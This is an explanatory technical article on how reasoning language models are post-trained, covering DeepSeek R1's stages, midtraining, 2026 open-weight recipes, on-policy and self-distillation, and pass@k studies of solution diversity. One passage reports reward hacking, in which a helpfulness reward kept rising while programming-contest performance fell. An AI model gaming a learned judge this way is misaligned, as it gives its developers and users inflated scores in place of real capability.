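The dataset also included traces for tasks that no program can check. For some of these, DeepSeek prompted DeepSeek-V3 to think before answering, in short paragraphs and a conversational tone, without technical formatting. It told the model to begin by working out who the user was and what they needed, including unstated needs. One such trace starts, "Okay, I need to help the user write a short poem". Annotators checked the outputs for accuracy. DeepSeek found that these traces helped the model interpret requests, for example by drawing attention to a required format. DeepSeek included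 no trace for simple messages such as "hello".

Traces of this kind came from a prompt about style, and no answer check selected them. R1's habits of writing traces for poems and for equations therefore have very different origins, but a reader can't tell this from the traces.

The final stage of reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek kept the answer checks and the language reward, and added the learned judges only for the last 400 steps. The helpfulness judge scored only the final summary, because DeepSeek wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The safety judge scored the whole response, including the trace, which meant it could directly discourage some kinds of reasoning text.

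DeepSeek kept this phase short because longer training against a learned judge led to reward hacking, in which a model earns a higher score without doing the task better. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek also made sampling less random because the earlier setting produced incoherent text at this stage. The final stage had its greatest effect on chat quality. It raised the AlpacaEval score by more than 25 points, but the AIME score by less than 2.

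The stages after R1-Zero took about 46,000 GPU-hours in total, including creating the SFT data, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero. Verma describes the sequence as a loop in which each stage supplies material for the next. Qwen3's training followed a similar order, with a cold start on long traces, reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a "fusion" stage and then more general reinforcement learning.

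### How each stage changes trace length

DeepSeek did not publish trace lengths for R1's intermediate models. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports trace lengths by training stage for a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained with SFT and then 100 steps of GRPO. The table shows results on the 2024 AIME.

| Stage | Accuracy | Format score | Average length in tokens |
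|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.8% | 77.5 | 6,629 |
| After SFT | 12.9% | 61.3 | 21,830 |
| After SFT and GRPO | 14.2% | 85.4 | 16,850 |

SFT more than tripled the length of responses and produced most of the gain in accuracy. GRPO then shortened responses by 23% and fixed their format, but changed accuracy little. Response length also rose after SFT and fell after GRPO on three other sets of contest problems.

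In R1-Zero, by contrast, reinforcement learning made traces about eight times as long, probably because the model started with short responses and had room to gain from longer ones. The small Qwen model had just learned to write very long responses. Some of these may have run on without finishing properly, which would explain why the format score rose as the length fell. The Qwen run lasted only a hundred steps, however, and traces might grow again with more training.

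### Midtraining on reasoning data

In many recent pipelines, imitation begins during midtraining, before post-training. Midtraining continues the base model's next-token training on a smaller, more carefully chosen collection of text. This collection now often includes reasoning traces, and when it does, the model imitates them on a very large scale. OLMo-3, for example, picked up the word "wait" during midtraining, well before its reinforcement learning.

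With ordinary models, researchers can't easily tell how much midtraining contributes, because nobody knows exactly what the pretraining data contained. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models with 100 million parameters entirely on artificial arithmetic stories. A program generated each story from a diagram of quantities, such as the numbers of animals in a zoo, and controlled how many operations the solution needed. The program could also check every step of a model's solution. An attempt counted as correct only if all the steps and the answer were right, so a lucky answer like the one in attempt D of the cafeteria problem would have failed.

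Pretraining covered 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then divided a fixed amount of computing between midtraining and GRPO, using problems with 11 to 14 operations for both. To compare costs, they converted reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of midtraining tokens:

equivalent tokens = 5/3 × problems × rollouts per problem × tokens per rollout

With 6 rollouts of 2,048 tokens, a single problem costs as much as 20,480 tokens of midtraining text.

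The best way to divide the budget between midtraining and GRPO depended on how hard the problems were. On new problems with 11 to 14 operations, midtraining alone or with 20% of the budget for GRPO beat the mixtures that relied mostly on GRPO, and the 20% mixture had the best accuracy on a single attempt. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were harder than any in training, giving GRPO 80% of the budget worked best. Combining midtraining with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on these problems.

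Zhang and colleagues conclude that a model learns basic skills in midtraining and explores how to combine them during reinforcement learning. They recommend devoting most of the training budget to midtraining if the model will face familiar kinds of problems, and to reinforcement learning if the problems will be much harder.

In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning transferred skills from one kind of story to another only if the pretraining data included some very simple problems of the second kind. A 0.1% share of these problems wasn't enough, but 1% was, even for stories with 20 operations. This fits the earlier results in which Llama models gained little from reinforcement learning until they had been trained on suitable text. Zhang and colleagues also cite work in which midtraining on structured reasoning data brought Llama models close to Qwen's performance after reinforcement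 learning.

These experiments are good evidence about the order of training stages and how to divide compute between them, because the researchers controlled everything the models had seen. They are weaker evidence about style, because the models were tiny and their midtraining text consisted of clean arithmetic solutions. A large model's midtraining data may include long traces from a teacher, with the teacher's phrasing and false starts.

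### Open-weight recipes in 2026

Recent pipelines use the same methods in different orders. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the successor to the pipeline behind R1 and V3. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models and their data, code and intermediate checkpoints. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes further training of two NVIDIA models, Nemotron 3 Nano and Ultra.

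| Model | Where it imitates | Where answers earn rewards | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Cold start and large SFT round | After each round of SFT | Reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek-V4 | First step for each specialist | Second step for each specialist | On-policy distillation |
| K2-Horizon, 375B | Midtraining and final SFT | Five specialists, between the two | SFT |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, for coding | 1.2 million traces | 2,847 problems, after SFT | Reinforcement learning |
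| Nemotron 3 Ultra, for coding | 477,642 traces | Before this SFT | SFT |

DeepSeek trains V4's specialists in the usual order, SFT and then GRPO, but it trains different versions for different amounts of reasoning. Each version has its own length penalty and context window during reinforcement learning, and users can choose between no thinking, "high" and "max". In "max" mode, the system prompt also includes an instruction to write out every intermediate step, alternative and rejected hypothesis, which accounts for part of the length of those traces.

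For tasks that a program can't check, DeepSeek writes scoring guidelines and has the model itself score the responses. It also trains this scoring with reinforcement learning. In the last stage, DeepSeek uses on-policy distillation to combine more than ten specialist models into one. This stage replaces the previous pipeline's reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. DeepSeek reports that distillation avoids the performance loss that often comes with merging weights or mixing tasks.

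The largest K2-Horizon model went straight from midtraining to reinforcement learning, without a cold start, because it had already done so much imitation learning. Its developers pretrained it on 15.1 trillion tokens, including synthetic mathematics and code reasoning, and midtrained it on about 1.9 trillion more, including reasoning and records of agents using tools. They then used reinforcement learning to train five specialists, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, and merged their weights in a few minutes.

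The merged model kept most of the specialists' gains but had gaps, such as unfamiliar formats for agent software. The developers filled these gaps with SFT on 330 billion tokens of demonstrations, about 30 times as much text as R1 saw in its large SFT round, counting repeated passes. SFT took 8.6 days and reinforcement learning took 4.7. With so much imitation at the end, the demonstrations may have shaped the style of the final traces more than the rewards did, although *K2-Horizon* does not isolate this effect.

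DeepSeek and the K2-Horizon team therefore disagree in practice about merging weights. Their results aren't directly comparable, because the two groups combined different specialists and the K2-Horizon team repaired its merged model with extra training.

In the Nemotron recipe, one company trains its models on traces from another company's model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, wrote all the SFT traces for both Nano and Ultra, with more for difficult problems. In some traces, the model improves a solution it had written earlier. After SFT, Nano went through GRPO, with 16 attempts at each of 64 problems per step. A program compiled and ran the code, and each attempt earned a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 otherwise. Ultra started from a checkpoint that had already been through RLVR, so SFT on DeepSeek's traces was its last training stage.

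Pipelines also differ in which traces the model learns to predict during SFT. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of a model, both trained with SFT on the same data mix and then with reinforcement learning. For the ordinary version, the developers removed all traces from the data. For the thinking version, they trained the model to predict only the last reply in a conversation and its trace, with the earlier turns as context. They then moved this target to different replies to make up to five training examples from each conversation.

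Small models sometimes need a different sequence. Long training on extended tasks made K2-Horizon's 3.7B and 7B models prone to repeating themselves, so the developers added a brief stage after SFT that taught them to avoid their own loops. The 0.9B model had trouble earlier, when reinforcement learning on mathematics late in midtraining made its outputs lose nearly all their variety. The developers alternated between mathematics and coding instead, trained two more specialists and merged them. For this model they also dropped the final SFT and used on-policy distillation from several teachers.

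## On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own attempts, as RLVR does. A stronger teacher model scores every token of each attempt, so the feedback is as detailed as in ordinary distillation.

### How it works

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an AI company's write-up from October 2025, describes the procedure. In outline:

1. The student writes a rollout for a question, as in RLVR.
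2. The teacher reads the rollout and computes, at each position, how likely it would have been to write each token. It generates nothing, so this takes a single pass.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.
4. The updated student writes new rollouts.

At each position, training reduces the reverse KL divergence between the two models:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ s × log(s / t)

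The sum runs over the vocabulary, and s and t are the student's and teacher's probabilities for a token, given the question and everything the student has written so far. The loss adds up these sums over the positions in a rollout, then averages the totals over rollouts.

Suppose a student model working on the cafeteria problem has just written the false line 23 − 20 = 4, and only three words could come next.

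| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Score, log(t / s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.7 | 0.4 | +0.560 |
| Then | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.916 |
| So | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The last column is the score a word gets if the student writes it. The student's average score is 0.4 × 0.560 − 0.5 × 0.916 = −0.234, so the reverse KL is 0.234. Training therefore teaches the student to recover from its own mistakes, which the teacher's solutions might never have covered.

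Thinking Machines Lab uses these scores as the advantages in a reinforcement learning update, so each token has its own advantage, unlike in GRPO. If the training code already includes a KL penalty, the change can be a single line that replaces the reference model with the teacher.

One of the lab's examples is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because the ice melts, but the student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The largest penalties fell on tokens that began a misleading phrase. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty, because it was predictable from the text before it.

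The method can train on unfinished rollouts and doesn't need an answer check. However, it requires the teacher's probabilities, which many commercial providers don't release, and a token that the teacher wrongly prefers still gets a good score.

### Forward and reverse KL

Swapping the teacher and student in the formula gives the forward KL, Σ t × log(t / s). For the three words above, it is 0.7 × 0.560 − 0.2 × 0.916, or about 0.208. Ordinary distillation minimizes the forward KL because it averages over the teacher's text.

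The two values are close here, but they can rank students differently. Suppose the teacher gives two good continuations a probability of 0.49 each and a bad one 0.02.

| Student's probabilities | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 (nearly always the same good one) | 0.63 | 1.58 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 (both good ones, but often the bad one) | 0.90 | 0.42 |

Reverse KL mainly penalizes a student for writing things the teacher wouldn't, so the narrow student scores better on it. The student that covers both good continuations scores better on forward KL, even though 40% of its output is bad, because forward KL mainly penalizes missing things the teacher would write.

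Reverse KL also provides little useful signal if the student never writes the right token. According to Thinking Machines Lab, supervised fine-tuning can teach a student to produce new tokens, while reverse KL selects among those it already produces. This is a good reason to begin with a round of ordinary distillation.

### From small T5 models to Qwen3

The idea comes from robotics, where a learner acts and an expert labels the situations it gets into. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) applied it to Google's T5 models, with a teacher of about 3 billion parameters and students of 77 to 800 million. The paper's method, generalized knowledge distillation, lets developers choose the divergence and how much of the training text the student writes.

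Training entirely on the student's own text improved arithmetic reasoning 1.9 times as much as the usual distillation methods did, and summarization 2.1 times as much. On summarization, moving from forward to reverse KL made outputs less varied but often better. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the best divergence depends on the task.

The Qwen team used on-policy distillation for most of its 2025 model family. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a four-stage pipeline for the largest models and one that needs less compute for six smaller models with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. The small models first learn from text that larger models generated, both with and without reasoning traces. They then generate their own responses, and training aligns their probabilities with those of Qwen3-32B or the 235-billion-parameter flagship. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same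 two phases for small models that also process images.

To compare the two methods, the team trained an 8B model further after the first phase with either reinforcement learning or on-policy distillation, using only mathematics and coding questions.

| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After ordinary distillation | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
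| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than reinforcement learning on every test with a tenth of the compute. That figure covers only this stage and excludes the reinforcement learning already used to train the teacher.

Thinking Machines Lab got a similar result with public data. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 traces, which brought the model to 60% on the 2024 AIME, and then about 150 steps of on-policy distillation took it to 70%. The lab estimates that reaching 70% with more fine-tuning would have taken 2 million traces and 9 to 30 times as much computation. The lower figure applies if the traces already exist, and the higher one includes the computation needed to generate them. The lab extrapolated both figures from a trend line because it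 didn't run the larger fine-tuning job.

In another experiment, the lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as a teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched the teacher's AIME score in fewer than 10 steps. The lab thinks the student needs fewer steps because reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for a good strategy, while the student only has to learn the strategy the search found.

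The method can also restore skills that a model loses during fine-tuning. When the lab fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mix of company documents and chat data, the model's score on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the company score to 41%.

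### When a better teacher doesn't help

A teacher with higher scores isn't always useful. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that distillation succeeds only if the teacher and student have compatible thinking patterns and the teacher has capabilities the student hasn't already encountered in training. A larger model from the same family, trained on the same data, may not have any such capabilities.

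Training can also break down partway. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports a run in which a 0.6B student learned logic puzzles from an 8B teacher trained with GRPO. The student improved at first, then collapsed, and was still below the teacher after recovering. The paper's modified method, OPRD, avoided the collapse and eventually beat the teacher's 64.5%.

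### A model as its own teacher

The strongest models have no stronger teacher, but they can learn through self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the student with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, describes this as replacing capability with information.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, call their version on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). In their example, the student sees only a request for the derivative of 3x² + 2x − 5 at x = 2. The teacher's prompt also contains the solution, 6(2) + 2 = 14, and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. The teacher only scores the student's attempt and never writes a solution itself. The prompt is meant to make the teacher's probabilities more natural.

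They tested OPSD on Qwen3 models, which let users turn the reasoning trace on or off. The student wrote its attempts with thinking off, and the teacher scored them with thinking on. The table gives average accuracy with thinking on for the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the 2025 HMMT.

| Model | Before | SFT | GRPO, best checkpoint | OPSD, best checkpoint | OPSD, step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 64.8% | 63.4% |
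| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 63.6% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 43.4% | 42.5% |

OPSD needed one 1,024-token attempt per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens. Its accuracy gains over GRPO were under one point except on the smallest model.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues got their best results with forward KL. It raised the 1.7B model's AIME 2025 score from 36.7% to 43.9% after 50 steps, compared with 37.5% for reverse KL, the version Thinking Machines Lab had used. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* finds that the effect of the choice of KL varies by model, so this result may not carry over to others.

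A related method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), shows the teacher a successful attempt by the same student, along with feedback such as error messages from failed code tests. Its developers reported a 7.6% improvement over GRPO on LiveCodeBench.

### The October 2026 reproduction

*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) repeated both sets of experiments and found weaker gains. SDPO's developers had evaluated it on the same coding problems they used for training, holding back half of each problem's test cases. A program that passes the visible tests usually passes the hidden ones too, so Adhinarta and colleagues set aside half of the problems and trained three models on the rest for 200 steps. On the unseen problems, GRPO gained 2.6 to 4.9 points, while SDPO lost 0.5 to 9.9.

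SDPO learned the training problems faster and was ahead of GRPO at 80 steps, about where the original comparison stopped, but GRPO overtook it on the two Qwen models after about 160 steps. In science and tool use, the two methods ended with similar average accuracy on the subjects they had trained on. But training with SDPO on any one of four sciences lowered accuracy in the other areas by 7 to 17 points on average, while GRPO caused no such loss.

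To test whether the solution in the teacher's prompt mattered for OPSD, the researchers either removed it or replaced it with the solution to a different problem. These are Qwen3-8B's average scores on the same three contests.

| Solution shown to the teacher | Thinking teacher, student tested with thinking on | Thinking teacher, student tested with thinking off | Non-thinking teacher, student tested with thinking off |
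|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 65.0% | 33.1% | 19.5% |
| None | 65.3% | 44.6% | 20.4% |
| One from another problem | 65.1% | 33.2% | 19.1% |
| Before training | 63.1% | 19.3% | 19.3% |

The correct solution never helped meaningfully, and in one column the student did over 11 points better without it. Performance depended instead on whether the teacher was thinking. The student learned to reason at length even with its own thinking mode off, and it didn't need a solution to learn this. Ordinary SFT on long traces taught the same behavior more effectively, raising the thinking-off average to 50.0%.

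Adhinarta and colleagues still saw a gain of 7.4 points for the 1.7B model with thinking on, so OPSD's largest reported improvement replicates reasonably well. But most of that gain also appeared with a non-thinking teacher, so OPSD's explanation for the improvement doesn't hold up.

They also compared the direction of each method's update with the direction that would raise the reward on held-out problems. For the Qwen models, the updates from all 24 versions of OPSD pointed slightly away from that direction. This test is weaker evidence than the scores because it describes only small steps from the starting model, and some of those same versions greatly improved thinking-off accuracy.

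Two papers from November 2026 also suggest that the teacher doesn't need a correct solution. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) finds that thinking teachers improve non-thinking students with 4B and 8B parameters whether or not the teacher sees the solution. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher solutions from a larger model and found that wrong ones worked about as well as right ones. They suggest that the student benefits from the larger model's reasoning even when it leads to a wrong answer. A simpler explanation, given the reproduction, is that the teacher hardly uses the solution.

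Radevski and colleagues also found that SFT on wrong solutions produced significantly weaker students than SFT on right ones. In Li, Cao and colleagues' experiment with a 32B student, training on wrong answers lowered scores by only about 3 points, so the size of this effect probably depends on the student and the data.

The reproduction covers two recipes on Qwen3 and OLMo-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Its results are not evidence against on-policy distillation from a separate, stronger teacher, which is much better supported.

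### Adding answer checks to the teacher's scores

A teacher's scores don't depend on whether the answer is right. The obvious remedy is to add a reward for right answers, and Agarwal and colleagues had already written down such a combined objective in 2023:

(1 − α) × reward − α × divergence from the teacher

In *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation*, Shi, Ermon and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 students on the teacher's scores alone, on those scores plus GRPO, and with their own method, VOPD. They report that simply adding GRPO to the teacher's scores does little for mathematical reasoning. The table gives average accuracy over eight mathematics tests.

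| Method | 4B student | 1.7B student |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.97% | 31.01% |
| On-policy distillation | 64.71% | 50.88% |
| On-policy distillation plus GRPO | 64.75% | 50.97% |
| ExOPD | 65.25% | 52.34% |
| VOPD | 66.38% | 53.32% |

VOPD uses the answer check to decide how far to trust the teacher on each question. The student makes four attempts, and the method measures the correlation c between the attempts' rewards and the teacher's preference for them, relative to a frozen copy of the original student. The student then moves toward a target proportional to

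t × (t / r)^(λc)

where t is the teacher's probability for a token, r is the frozen copy's and λ is 0.25. In the earlier example, the teacher gave "Wait" a probability of 0.7. If the frozen copy has the student's probabilities from that table and c is 1, the target for "Wait" rises to about 0.76. If c is −1, meaning that the teacher preferred the wrong attempts, the target falls to about 0.63.

ExOPD exaggerates the teacher's preferences by the same amount on every question, without checking the answers. It achieved over half of VOPD's gain for the 1.7B student and about a third for the 4B student. In about 65% of the smaller student's groups, all four attempts were right or all were wrong, so the correlation was undefined and VOPD also used the fixed amount. Checking the answers seems to help by only about a point.

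Shi and colleagues also describe several other ways of combining the signals. In RLSD and RLCSD, the answer check determines whether an attempt is reinforced or discouraged, and the teacher determines how strongly for each token. In OPDVR, an attempt's correctness determines whether the teacher's update applies.

Developers can also train a teacher with reinforcement learning and then distill it into a student. Shi and colleagues did this with a 4B teacher, and their 4B student, trained with VOPD, scored an average of 2.2 points higher than the teacher. DeepSeek-V4's pipeline follows the same order on a much larger scale.

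### Trace length and expressions of doubt

Self-distillation can make traces much longer or shorter, depending on how the teacher differs from the student. In Adhinarta and colleagues' experiments, thinking teachers made non-thinking students' responses 2.7 to 5.8 times as long. Some students wrote a closing "think" tag and then a clean solution in up to 70% of cases, although their responses were supposed to have no trace. With non-thinking teachers, responses were 0.8 to 2.5 times their original length.

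Models that already reason at length can lose some of that habit through on-policy distillation. Adhinarta and colleagues cite several 2026 studies in which a teacher that could see the solution in its prompt rarely favoured words such as "wait", "hmmm" and "perhaps". Its students wrote shorter traces and became worse at correcting their mistakes. The teacher has little reason to express doubt, but a student without the solution may still need to check its work.

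Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, noticed the same problem when they asked Qwen3 models to expand expert solutions into full traces. These traces contained fewer self-corrections and often mentioned the solution the model was supposed to be working without. To avoid this, they had one copy of the model propose each token without seeing the solution. A second copy, which saw the solution, replaced a token only if it assigned that token too low a probability. This kept more of the model's usual reasoning patterns.

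The method is off-policy because the student trains on a fixed set of these traces. It also discourages the student from imitating a copy that has seen only the intermediate results and tends to jump from one to the next. The trained models matched or exceeded the originals with half as many tokens, so a trace can be shorter without the reasoning being worse.

The scores depend heavily on style. Zhao, Xie and colleagues found that the teacher's and student's predictions often differed more on connecting words than on numbers and operators, and that a few stylistic tokens could dominate training. They capped each token's contribution to the loss, and without this cap the 1.7B model's accuracy collapsed during training.

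## Whether each method widens or narrows the range of solutions

A model's average score can rise even if it stops using a rare approach that was the only one to work on certain problems. To detect such losses, researchers let a model attempt each problem many times and count the problems it solves at least once. By this measure, distillation from a strong teacher often widens the range of problems a model can solve. RLVR often seems to narrow it, but researchers disagree about how general this narrowing is and whether the measure is fair.

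### One attempt and many attempts

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails all k times with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A benchmark score averages this over the problems, and the averaging can reverse the ranking of two models. Here are two models on two problems:

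| Model | Success rate, problem 1 | Success rate, problem 2 | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| B | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Model B is nearly three times as accurate as model A on a single attempt, but A overtakes it when each gets seven attempts (k = 7). A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, while a model with a success rate of 0 never solves it. Training that turned A into B would still look like progress on an ordinary benchmark.

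Researchers don't know p, so they sample n attempts, count the c correct ones and work out what share of all possible groups of k attempts contains a success:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With one success in four attempts, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 0.5.

### Base models that overtake their trained versions

The dispute took its present form with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, coding and visual problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when the number of attempts, k, was small, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32B base model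 solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and measured both scores along the way.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
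| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps more than doubled accuracy and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. On new problems, the next 300 steps raised accuracy by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Five other algorithms, including PPO and DAPO, gave results similar to GRPO's at 150 steps. One of them, Reinforce++, had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on new problems.

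Comparing which problems each model solved gives more direct evidence. On the 2024 AIME, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained by the SimpleRL-Zoo project solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On about 50 consecutive coding problems, a starting model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved.

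Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but adds no new ones. As evidence, they showed that the base model assigns fairly high probability to the trained model's responses, though they checked this on only two AIME problems. The trained model's pass@k is lower partly because its sampling is less random. When they raised its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, until its output was as varied as the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's.

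### How RLVR loses hard problems

One likely reason GRPO can narrow the range of solutions is that the model learns nothing from a question when every rollout fails. If the model succeeds on 2 attempts in 256, all 8 rollouts in a group will fail about 94% of the time. Nearly every update therefore comes from easier questions, and those updates can make success on the harder question even less likely.

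Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, found this pattern in Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They sampled 256 responses to each question and grouped the questions by how many responses were correct. RLVR raised the 1.5B model's accuracy on the MATH-500 test from 60.6% to 74.2%, while pass@256, the share of questions with at least one correct response in 256, went from 97.2% to 97.0%. Of the test questions that the base model answered correctly 65 to 128 times, 83% moved into the group with the most correct responses. Of the 18 that it answered correctly 1 to 4 times, 11 stayed in the same group and 3 fell to no correct responses.

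A more recent experiment shows where in the trace the loss happens. Zhou and Li (*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, 2026) used the number game Countdown because a program can list every valid solution. They grouped solutions by their first number and operation. For example, one way to make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9 might begin "4 ×" and another "9 −". They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO and took 320 samples per problem at each checkpoint. Coverage in the table is the average share of a problem's valid solutions that the model found.

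| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The range of problems the model could solve grew at first and then shrank. Much of the early growth came from learning the answer format, since under 3% of the base model's outputs were valid. Step 50 is therefore a fairer starting point for comparison than the base model. By step 275, the model could no longer solve a third of the problems it could solve at step 50, and it could solve no new ones.

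Training had mostly stopped the model from starting these solutions, but it could still finish them. When Zhou and Li supplied just the first number and operation of a chosen solution, the share of attempts that completed it rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. They also tested 28 openings that the model had used at step 50 but never in 320 samples at step 275. Given the opening, the model completed a valid solution 53% of the time, compared with 48% at step 50, so training had preserved or even improved its ability to finish them.

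The same thing can happen on ordinary word problems. In one, Henry bakes 15 more cookies than twice last year's number, drops 5, and has 110 left. The Qwen 7B base model worked backward from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct attempts. After RLVR, the model never did so in 64 attempts and nearly always set up an equation. It still solved the problem, so this loss doesn't show up in pass@k.

Some of the lost range of solutions can be recovered. Zhou and Li blended some of the later layers of the final Countdown model with the same layers from step 50 of training, which raised coverage by 37% without reducing accuracy. Asking the model for a different method barely helped.

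### When distillation adds solutions

Yue and colleagues also tested DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B and found that its pass@k was well above its base model's at every k. They attribute this to new reasoning patterns the student learned from R1.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the gain came from the teacher's way of reasoning or from its knowledge by training a student that should learn only the way of reasoning. They fine-tuned the 1.5B base model on MATH training questions it had already solved at least once in 256 attempts, using up to four correct traces per question from QwQ-32B. They compared this student with DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size, whose 800,000 training samples probably contained mathematics that was new to it.

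Both students became more accurate, but only DeepSeek's clearly widened its range. On the 2025 AIME, its pass@256 was 70.0%, compared with 56.7% for the base model, which did no better with 512 attempts. The other student outperformed the base model only at small k. It also stopped solving some hard problems, much as an RLVR model does. Of the 18 test questions that the base model had rarely solved, this student never solved 7, compared with 2 for DeepSeek's student.

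Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation raises pass@k only when it brings new knowledge. Their experiment shows that imitating a reasoning model isn't enough by itself to raise pass@k. But they trained their student on at most 30,000 traces, all on questions it could already solve, while DeepSeek trained its student on far more traces, on more varied problems and from a different teacher. Any of these differences might explain part of the gap between the two students, and nobody measured the new knowledge directly.

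Variety in the training data also affects the range of solutions a model finds. Zhou and Li fine-tuned a 3B Qwen model on Countdown solutions listed by a program. When trained on one solution per problem, the model covered 47% of the valid solutions to new problems, and with eight it covered 77%. A comparable model trained with GRPO covered 27%, though it was more accurate on a single attempt.

### Counting distinct traces

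Pass@k counts solved problems, so it doesn't measure how many different ways a model can solve each one. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) compared the traces directly. They sampled 256 responses per problem, scored each pair of responses by how many short character sequences the two shared, and merged similar responses into clusters, treating each cluster as one distinct path. The table gives the average number of clusters per problem for 1.5B models, with correct paths first and incorrect ones second. AMC 2023 is an easier contest than the AIME.

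| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.4 / 88.2 | 4.4 / 97.1 | 15.1 / 52.3 |
| RLVR | 3.3 / 46.1 | 2.3 / 41.1 | 8.0 / 21.0 |
| Distilled from R1 | 22.2 / 82.2 | 14.4 / 67.2 | 26.4 / 36.1 |
| Distilled, then RLVR | 22.5 / 22.6 | 7.0 / 16.5 | 16.8 / 7.6 |

RLVR removed many incorrect paths and some correct ones, while distillation added correct paths. Matsutani and colleagues think developers get good results from SFT followed by reinforcement learning because SFT supplies solutions and reinforcement learning then removes mistakes.

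Higher accuracy alone explains some of these changes, because a more accurate model gives fewer wrong responses to sort into clusters and more right ones. The drop in correct paths after RLVR is therefore the most informative result, since the number of paths fell even though the model was right more often. The clustering is also based on wording, so it may count two phrasings of the same argument as different paths.

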